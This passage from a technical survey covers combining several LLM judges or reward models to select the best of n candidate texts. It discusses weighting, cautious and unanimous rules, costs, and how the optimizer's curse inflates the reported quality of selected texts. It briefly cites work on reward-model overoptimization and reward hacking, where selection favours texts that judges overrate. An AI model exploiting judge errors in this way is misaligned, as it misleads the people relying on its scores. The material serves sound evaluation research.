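The plain average lost almost all the benefit of selection, while weighting recovered most of it. Individual members' success rates differed by up to 37.5 points, so equal weights gave poor members far too much influence. Weaver, the researchers' own method, sets the weights as follows:

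1. Turn every score into a yes-or-no vote on whether the answer is correct, and drop the least useful members.
2. Count how often each pair of members agrees across all the answers.
3. Use a small labelled sample, about 1% of the data, to estimate what share of answers are correct.
4. Find the accuracies that best explain the agreement rates, assuming that members err independently.
5. Combine the votes using those accuracies, and select the answer most likely to be correct.

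Weaver also beat its most accurate member by up to 8.5% when the researchers added members in order of their true accuracy. This is the strongest evidence here that a panel can select better than any of its judges, but the questions had definite answers, many panel members were reward models, and step 4 assumes an independence that model judges usually lack. One refinement the researchers explored also groups questions by how many of their answers are correct, which a system in use wouldn't know.

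Feng and colleagues compared the consistency of panels of judges with that of each panel's best member. A panel of three strong judges gave inconsistent verdicts on 24.5% of pairs of answers from one model, compared with 25.0% for its best member. For three weaker judges, the figures were 40.0% and 41.5%. These figures measure consistency, not accuracy. Having a single judge write a rubric once per question and reuse it for every pair reduced inconsistency more, by 16.1%.

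For questions with definite answers, a panel of models can also help by solving the problem instead of judging the candidates. *LLMs as a Jury* used the answer most of the panel reached to select from 12 candidates. On 674 olympiad problems, this was right 72.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for choosing the most common answer among the candidates and 62.2% for having the model that wrote them score them. Picking a correct candidate whenever there was one would have reached 79.1%. The method doesn't work for essays or advice, because two good texts need not share a final answer.

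### Knowing the best judge beforehand

If one judge is much better than the others, it makes sense to use it alone, but a developer first has to identify it. In Landesberg's five-judge table, the overall correlation ranks the judges in the same order as recovery does. The correlation greatly overstates how well the judges select, but it would have identified the best one. Five judges on one dataset are too few to rely on this result. Landesberg describes the reference scores only as labels stored with the data, and if a model related to GPT-5.2 produced them, they may favour GPT-5.2.

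The best judge also changes with the task. Li and colleagues, who built Jury-on-Demand, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the strongest judge of whether summaries stuck to their source, but one of the weakest at judging whether they were complete. A public leaderboard gives some guidance in choosing a judge. The single reward model in the Weaver test was chosen for its rank on the RewardBench leaderboard, and it beat the plain average of the top ten on three of the four question sets.

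Checking a judge's consistency is cheaper because it needs no reference labels. Across 13 judges, Feng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between how often a judge contradicted itself and how often it was wrong on RewardBench 2. Their full test takes 19,500 calls per judge and costs under $7 with an inexpensive model. The test can rule out erratic judges but not consistently biased ones.

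A system can also learn which judge to use while it runs. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) describes a method that chooses among several cheap judges for each case and can pass the case to an expensive, reliable checker. This suits services that handle many similar requests, because the system needs enough checked cases to learn from.

### Lowest scores and penalties for disagreement

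Selection tends to pick out overrated texts, so some rules deliberately give less weight to high scores that not every judge supports. The simplest uses the lowest score from any judge. Another subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

cautious score = mean − λ × variance of the judges' scores

Here λ sets the size of the penalty. In the three-judge example, the rules give these results with λ = 0.5:

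| Text | Judges' scores | Mean | Lowest score | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 6, 5 | 7.0 | 5 | 4.67 |
| B | 7, 7, 6 | 6.67 | 6 | 6.56 |
| C | 4, 8, 4 | 5.33 | 4 | 3.56 |

The mean picks A, but both cautious rules pick B. Any λ above 0.075 changes the winner from A to B. The right λ depends on the rating scale, because multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies their mean by ten but their variance by 100.

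These rules guard against a judge that overrates a text, but they make it easier for one judge to cause a good one to be rejected. If Judge 1 were corrupted and gave B a 1, that would become B's lowest score and A would win. A parsing failure that returned zero would have the same effect. Neither rule helps when every judge overrates the same text. A penalty for disagreement may also count against unusual but excellent writing, since Song, Zheng and Xu found that judges tended to agree less about better models' texts. Using the lowest score would, however, have preserved GPT-5.1's warning about the illegal tutoring business, which the mean hid.

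The main evidence for these rules in selection comes from Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five small reward models on the same data, differing only in their random starting point, and used a much larger reward model as the standard of true quality. In one version, they mislabelled 25% of the training data to imitate disagreement among people. They selected from up to 12,500 answers per prompt.

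Combining the five models improved the quality of the selected answers by up to about 30% with clean training data and 75% with mislabelled data. With mislabelled data, selecting by the plain mean eventually lowered quality as the number of candidates grew, because more of the selected answers were ones the reward models had scored too highly. Using the lowest score or penalising disagreement between the models avoided this.

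Coste and colleagues compared the panel with the average single reward model, not the best one, so their study doesn't show that a panel beats its best member. They also used an extreme number of candidates. Their measure of selection strength for n candidates, log n − (n − 1)/n, is 8.4 for 12,500 candidates but only 0.6 for four, so caution probably matters much less in a system that generates a handful of answers.

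Later work has mostly developed the theory or applied the idea to training. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model where quality is normally distributed, a suitable cautious rule can select better texts than ordinary best-of-n. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses the lowest estimate from a set of models as a training target.

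In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and scientific questions using scores from five judges. Training on a plain average of the scores did no better than using the best single judge. Giving more weight to confident judges and ignoring answers on which the judges strongly disagreed did better than any single judge. That result doesn't transfer directly to best-of-n selection, because skipping a disputed answer does little harm in training, but a best-of-n system that skips one may lose its best candidate.

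### Unanimous acceptance

The strictest rule accepts a text only if every judge approves it. In the three-judge example, only B would pass with a pass mark of 6, and no text would pass with a pass mark of 7.

In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) tested this rule on database queries written by AI. Six open models each answered 82 requests, giving 492 queries. The researchers counted a query as correct only if it returned the right result on ten databases. They then tried every possible jury of one to six of the same models.

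Single judges varied widely, and some accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best juries of two or three accepted almost all the correct queries and slightly fewer wrong ones. Juries of four or five accepted few wrong queries but also rejected many more correct ones. Each added judge can only make the rule stricter, so its value depends on whether it reduces wrong acceptances faster than correct ones.

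Suppose each judge accepts 95% of good outputs and 60% of bad ones. If their errors were independent, unanimous juries would perform as follows:

| Judges | Good outputs accepted | Bad outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 60% |
| 3 | 86% | 22% |
| 5 | 77% | 8% |

Using two or three judges improved results only slightly in the study, which suggests that the judges accepted many of the same wrong queries. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that on at least five of seven panels, even the two judges that agreed least with each other agreed more than the best judge did with the reference labels.

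Results also depended on which models were on the jury. Juries that included the two strongest models tended to do best, and some juries checked one model's queries well but another's poorly. Five of the six models answered almost every request correctly, so few of the 492 queries were wrong, which makes the false-acceptance rates less certain.

Rejecting good outputs matters less when there are several candidates. If a jury of five independently accepted each good output 77% of the time, it would reject all four candidates in a good set only 0.3% of the time. But if all four were bad, it would accept at least one 28% of the time. Unanimity also doesn't rank the texts that pass, so the system still needs a score to choose among them and a fallback, such as generating more answers, if none pass.

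### What each method costs

The table shows the number of judge calls per prompt. All-pairs comparison counts each pair in both orders.

| Method | 4 candidates | 16 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, one run | 4 | 16 |
| One judge, eight runs | 32 | 128 |
| Three judges, one run each | 12 | 48 |
| One judge, all pairs | 12 | 240 |
| Three judges, all pairs | 36 | 720 |

With four candidates, a panel of three takes as many calls as one judge comparing every pair, but with 16, the panel takes a fifth as many. Each comparison call is also longer, because the judge reads two answers. In Landesberg's strict test, comparisons took 1.5 times as many calls as separate scores but 2.1 to 2.4 times as many tokens. A knockout tournament would need only 15 pairs for 16 candidates, though a single wrong verdict could eliminate the best one.

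A system can get most of the benefit of repeated runs with fewer calls by scoring each candidate once and rerunning the judge only on the top two when their scores are close. In a simulation on 500 prompts, Landesberg found that this raised accuracy from 48.4% to 51.0% with an average of 7.7 calls per prompt, while scoring all four candidates five times reached 51.4% with 20 calls.

The choice of model can affect the cost more than the number of runs. Lail and Markham found that eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini were more accurate than one run of GPT-5.4 (79.2% compared with 71.7%) and cost only 1.2 times as much. With a sentence of task-specific instructions added, the small model reached 81.5%, matching eight runs of the large model without that sentence at about a quarter of the cost. Their best result, 85.8% at 1.3 times the cost of one GPT-5.4 run, also came from a small model.

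A large panel takes far more computation, but a small model can learn to imitate it. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model with 400 million parameters on Weaver's combined scores, and it kept 98.2% of Weaver's performance on held-out science questions. Judging 100 answers took 1.01 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of calculations) instead of 35.35, a saving of about 97%, although the paper's headline figure is 99.97%.

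## The quality reported for the selected text

After a system selects a text, its developer usually wants to know how good that text is. Judging errors can make the text's score, which is the obvious estimate, too high in two ways.

A panel of judges may be too lenient towards every answer to a prompt, which raises the reported score without changing which one is selected. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) separates this error from errors that favour one candidate over another.

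The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, because a text is more likely to come first if the judges overrated it. This happens even if the judges are right on average across all the candidates. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

### The size of the overstatement

The overstatement has a simple formula if true quality and judging error are unrelated and both follow a normal distribution. Let T be the variance of true quality across the candidates and E the variance of the error in their final scores. Let m be the expected highest value among n random draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for sixteen. Compared with the average candidate, the winner has

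expected score = m × √(T + E)

expected true quality = m × T / √(T + E)

expected overstatement = m × E / √(T + E)

On average, only a fraction T / (T + E) of the winning text's lead in score reflects higher quality, where T is the variance in scores due to quality and E is the remaining variance.

The table applies the formula to four candidates. As in the earlier example, the variance is 1 for true quality, 2 for one judge's error and 1.04 for the average error of five judges.

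| Compared with the average candidate | One judge | Mean of five judges |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's score | 1.78 | 1.47 |
| Winner's true quality | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Overstatement | 1.19 | 0.75 |

The panel selects a better text than the single judge does, but reports a lower score for its selection. A developer who compared the two methods by their average winning scores would wrongly choose the single judge.

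Generating more candidates increases the overstatement. With sixteen candidates, one judge's winner scores 3.06 points above average but is only 1.02 points better than average. The overstatement is also larger when the candidates are similar in quality. If all four were equally good, one judge's winner would still score 1.46 points above average, entirely because of error in the judge's scores.

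Judging errors may not follow a normal distribution. Afrin and Shihab prove that if extreme errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, the expected overstatement, apart from general leniency, is at most √(2 × E × log n). For the single judge in the example, this limit is 2.35, about twice the estimate from the normal formula.

Adding judges can't remove the part of the overstatement that comes from errors they share. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, calculates the overstatement for a leaderboard of 20 equally good models, with scores in log-odds. One judge overstates the winner's score by 2.09. Ten judges reduce this to 0.66 if their lasting preferences are unrelated, but only to 1.07 if those preferences have a correlation of 0.9. With that correlation, no number of judges could bring it below 0.89.

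### Tests of panels

Afrin and Shihab measured the overstatement with five reward models as judges. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems, and an answer key showed which were correct. The researchers tried every possible panel of the five judges and used 120 of the problems for the final test.

The full panel overstated the winner's quality by 0.107 less than the average single judge did, on a scale where a correct answer counts as 1. It also selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often, though this improvement is less certain (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8 points).

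The panel improved on its best member more clearly in the scores it reported than in the answers it selected. The best judge, which the researchers identified on separate problems, overstated the quality of its selected answers by 0.104 more than the panel did. It selected a correct answer on 9 of the 120 problems and the panel on 12, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 44 of the problems had a correct answer among the candidates, so neither method did well.

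Their earlier test used answers from two small models to 200 prompts, with a separate reward model's scores as the standard of quality. Going from one judge to four reduced the overstatement by 33% for one model's answers and 46% for the other's, but the selected answers' shortfall from the best candidate fell by only 10% and 16%. The test also changed which judges were on the panel, so it can't isolate the effect of panel size. Still, both tests suggest that a panel can make the reported score considerably more accurate while improving the selected text only a little.

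### Selecting and reporting with the same data

Benchmark research has the same problem when developers try many prompts on a set of questions and report the best prompt's score on those questions. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with two equally good systems. The more prompts were tried on a system, the more its best score overstated its quality, so a longer search could make one system look better than the other.

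They also searched for prompts for eleven open models, using mathematics and law questions and two search methods. The best prompt's reported accuracy was 1.0 to 3.1 points above the study's reference value on average, depending on the subject and the search method. The reference value is a weighted average over all the shortlisted prompts, not the best prompt's true accuracy, and the weights barely favour the better prompts. If one of two prompts is 10 points more accurate, it gets 52.5% of the weight. So part of the gap exists because the best prompt really is better than the average one.

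A cleaner estimate in the same study comes from selecting a prompt on half the questions, measuring its accuracy on the other half, and averaging the results over several random splits. These averages were 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than the winning scores in all four combinations of subject and search method. The difference is roughly how much using the same questions to select and score prompts inflated the reported accuracy.

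The effect was much larger in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), in which models rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model proposed four rewrites, scored them on a small set of questions, and kept the best one if it beat the current instructions. Hu and Tang compared each loop's final score with its accuracy on 600 questions that the loop never used.

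With 16 questions for selection, the final score was 13 to 20 points too high, compared with 1 to 5 points with 256 questions. When one model started from instructions that were already good, the reported gains from loops with 16 questions were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but accuracy on the unused questions fell by 2.2 points on the first task and didn't change on the second.

Hu and Tang also used their data to test the normal formula. With 16 questions, the top-scoring rewrite's real lead over the average rewrite was 1% to 51% of its measured lead, depending on the model and task. Across nine settings and several sizes of question set, the formula's prediction of this share was off by 6.4 percentage points on average. It tended to overestimate the share when a few rewrites were much worse than the rest.

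Larger question sets made the reported scores more accurate but didn't always lead to better instructions. With 256 questions instead of 16, one model's real gain on a question-classification task rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but there was no clear improvement on mathematics.

Neither study tests panels of judges. Both measure accuracy against known answers, so most of the error comes from having too few questions. This error is easier to remove than a model judge's, because new questions bring different errors, while a judge that scores the same text again may repeat its earlier mistake. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and final instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported gain. The typical error fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points, which is still as large as many of the gains.

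### Scoring the winner again

A new score is still too high on average if its errors overlap with those that helped the text win. For the winner, the expected new score above the average candidate is

m × (T + variance of the error common to both scores) / √(T + E)

In the running example, each judge's error variance of 2 again consists of 0.8 from error shared by all the judges, 0.6 from the judge's own lasting error and 0.6 from variation between runs. The table shows what different evaluators would report for the selected text.

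| Source of the reported score | Text selected by one judge | Text selected by five judges |
|---|---|---|
| The scores used for selection | 1.78 | 1.47 |
| The same judge or panel, run again | 1.43 | 1.38 |
| A similar judge kept out of selection | 1.07 | 1.30 |
| An evaluator with unrelated errors | 0.59 | 0.72 |

Only the last row gives a quality estimate that is right on average. Running the same judge again removes only the effect of chance in the first run, and a similar judge that wasn't used for selection still shares some errors with the judges that were.

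The outside judge ranks the two methods correctly but overstates the panel's advantage, putting it at 0.23 points when the true difference is 0.13. Averaging five judges removes much of their individual error, so the error they share has more influence on which text is selected. An outside judge with the same shared error therefore overrates the panel's selections more than the other method's.

A panel can also partly serve as its own outside judge. With five judges, the system can select a text using four and score it with the fifth, then repeat this with each judge left out in turn and average the scores. This needs no extra calls if the judges score each candidate separately. But the average would still be about as inflated as the score from a similar outside judge, because the judge left out shares errors with the other four.

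Another option is to shrink the winner's lead to the part that is likely to be real. In the example, multiplying the panel's 1.47 by its true share of 0.49 gives the correct 0.72. But the true share is hard to estimate. If a developer treats everything the judges agree on as quality, the estimated share is 0.88 and the corrected lead is 1.30, which is still far too high. Afrin and Shihab prove that the true share can't be determined from the judges' scores without further assumptions.

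Arbuzov suggests measuring the judges' shared error on cases with known answers, using repeated runs to separate each judge's lasting errors from random ones. This measurement is useful for reporting only if the judges make similar errors on those cases and on the texts the system selects.

### An outside grader in practice

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had small models write 4 to 40 answers to medical and scientific questions. One of two judges, GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-30B, selected the best answer. A larger model that took no part in the selection, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the selected answer.

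The selected answers scored higher than a single unselected answer in all 32 combinations tested. The average gain rose from 7.8 points with 4 candidates to 17.2 points with 40. These gains are much better evidence of quality than the selecting judge's own scores, because errors made only by that judge can't raise the grade.

Part of the gain could still come from errors that the judge and the grader share. GPT-OSS-20B comes from the same model family as the grader, and all three models scored answers against rubrics written for each question. If a rubric omits something important, the judge and the grader may both miss it.

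The steady growth in the measured gain with more candidates doesn't show whether the gain comes from real quality or shared error, because in the normal formula both kinds of gain grow in proportion to m. Going from 4 to 40 candidates raises m from 1.03 to 2.16, a factor of 2.1, which is close to the factor of 2.2 by which the measured gain grew.

In another experiment in the same study, the judges chose which partly written answers a model should continue, and the same grader scored the finished answers. Qwen3-30B's choices got higher grades than GPT-OSS-20B's in all 12 comparisons, so a preference within the GPT-OSS family can't explain the grader's results by itself. Qwen3-30B may still share other errors with the grader.

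The optimizer's curse also affects the study's benchmark for perfect selection, which is the highest grade that GPT-OSS-120B gave to any candidate. The candidate with that grade may be the one the grader overrated most, so the benchmark is probably too high. Using it to calculate recovery would make the judges seem to have missed more good answers than they did.

Two graders that took no part in selection can also disagree with each other. Afrin and Shihab compared two such graders from different model families and found that their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, the estimated loss from imperfect selection therefore depended on which grader the researchers used. A developer who had tried only one of them would not have detected this problem.

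### Human ratings on a sample

Human ratings are the most direct check on errors that models share. They are expensive, but people can rate the selected texts for only a random sample of prompts, using the same scale as the panel. The average amount by which the panel's scores exceed the human ratings estimates how much the panel overstates the quality of the texts it selects. The developer can subtract this amount from the reported average, though doing so doesn't correct the score of any particular text.

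People need to rate the selected texts, not a random sample of candidates, because a panel that is accurate on average across all candidates can still overrate its winners, as the formula shows. The developer also has to measure the correction again if the number of candidates changes. In the example with one judge, the overstatement is 1.19 points with 4 candidates and 2.04 with 16.

If the aim is only to compare a panel with a single judge, human raters can skip the prompts where both select the same text. If the two methods choose different texts on 30% of prompts, and raters score the panel's choices 0.5 points higher on average there, the panel's average advantage across all prompts is 0.15 points. Raters should not know which method selected which text.

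### The combining rule changes the reported score

The reported score depends on how the system combines the judgments, even when the judges and the text are the same. In the three-judge example, text B has a median of 7, a mean of 6.67 and a lowest score of 6.

Two rules can also lead to different texts with the same reported score. Selecting by the mean gives A, with a score of 7.0, while selecting by the median gives B, with a score of 7.

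Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DLawBench*, measured how much the rule for combining scores matters in a test of legal consultation. Language models interviewed a simulated client and wrote a legal memo. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then each scored the results from 0 to 1 against detailed criteria. The benchmark takes the median of the three scores. The researchers used 168,383 sets of three scores to calculate what would happen if it took the mean instead.

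| What the score measures | Average change | Share of scores that change by more than 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the client the right questions | 0.061 | 50.3% |
| Addressing the legal issues | 0.066 | 51.3% |
| Covering the facts | 0.037 | 27.3% |
| Interpreting the facts correctly | 0.035 | 25.9% |
| Supporting claims with evidence | 0.037 | 28.7% |

With three judges, the mean differs from the median when one outer score is further from the middle score than the other is:

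mean − median = ((highest − middle) − (middle − lowest)) / 3

The mean and median can differ by at most 0.333 on this scale, which happens when two judges give 0 and the third gives 1, or the reverse. The researchers prefer the median in such cases because it matches the majority, whereas the mean is a score that no judge chose. This argument is good for single yes-or-no criteria but weaker for scores that combine many criteria, where an intermediate value is normal.

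These figures are the average size of the change in an individual score, whether up or down. Changes in opposite directions partly cancel in a model's overall average, so the table doesn't show how far the leaderboard would move. But for a system that reports a score for one selected text, the change in an individual score is the relevant figure.

The leaderboard also mixes medians and means. A judge doesn't score models from its own company, and when only two judges remain, the benchmark averages their scores. Qwen3.6-Max-Preview scored 0.435 for legal reasoning using the median of three judges, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.433 using the mean of two. The gap is too small to interpret when the scores come from different sets of judges and are combined differently.

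Zhang and colleagues also compared the panel's verdicts with those of legal experts. On 422 criteria from 40 consultations, the panel matched the experts' majority verdict 95.5% of the time. This agreement supports the panel's judgment on typical consultations, but it doesn't show how accurate the panel would be on the highest-scoring of several memos, where its errors are more likely to favour the memo.

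### A rank is not a level of quality

A consensus ranking shows which candidate the panel prefers but not how good that candidate is. The best of four poor answers and the best of four excellent answers both rank first. Arbuzov points out that any rule that uses only the order of scores accepts as many candidates from a weak pool as from a strong one.

Borda points have the same limitation, since a text that every judge ranks first gets the maximum whatever its quality. Bradley-Terry strengths don't measure absolute quality either, because the model uses only the differences between them. Adding 10 to every strength leaves all the predicted results unchanged, so a strength of 0.47 on one prompt can't be compared with 0.47 on another.

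A system that selects by ranking therefore needs a separate measurement of the winner's quality, such as a rubric score from a judge or a person. This score can still be too high if it comes from the judges that ranked the texts, because the preferences that put the winner first may also raise its score. An outside evaluator is better because it took no part in the ranking.

The system can also compare each winner with a reference answer of known quality to the same prompt. If the winners beat good reference answers on 60% of prompts, the developer learns something about their absolute quality, which a ranking of the candidates can't show. The result depends on how good the references are and how accurately the judge compares the answers. The developer also has to use the same references when comparing selection methods.
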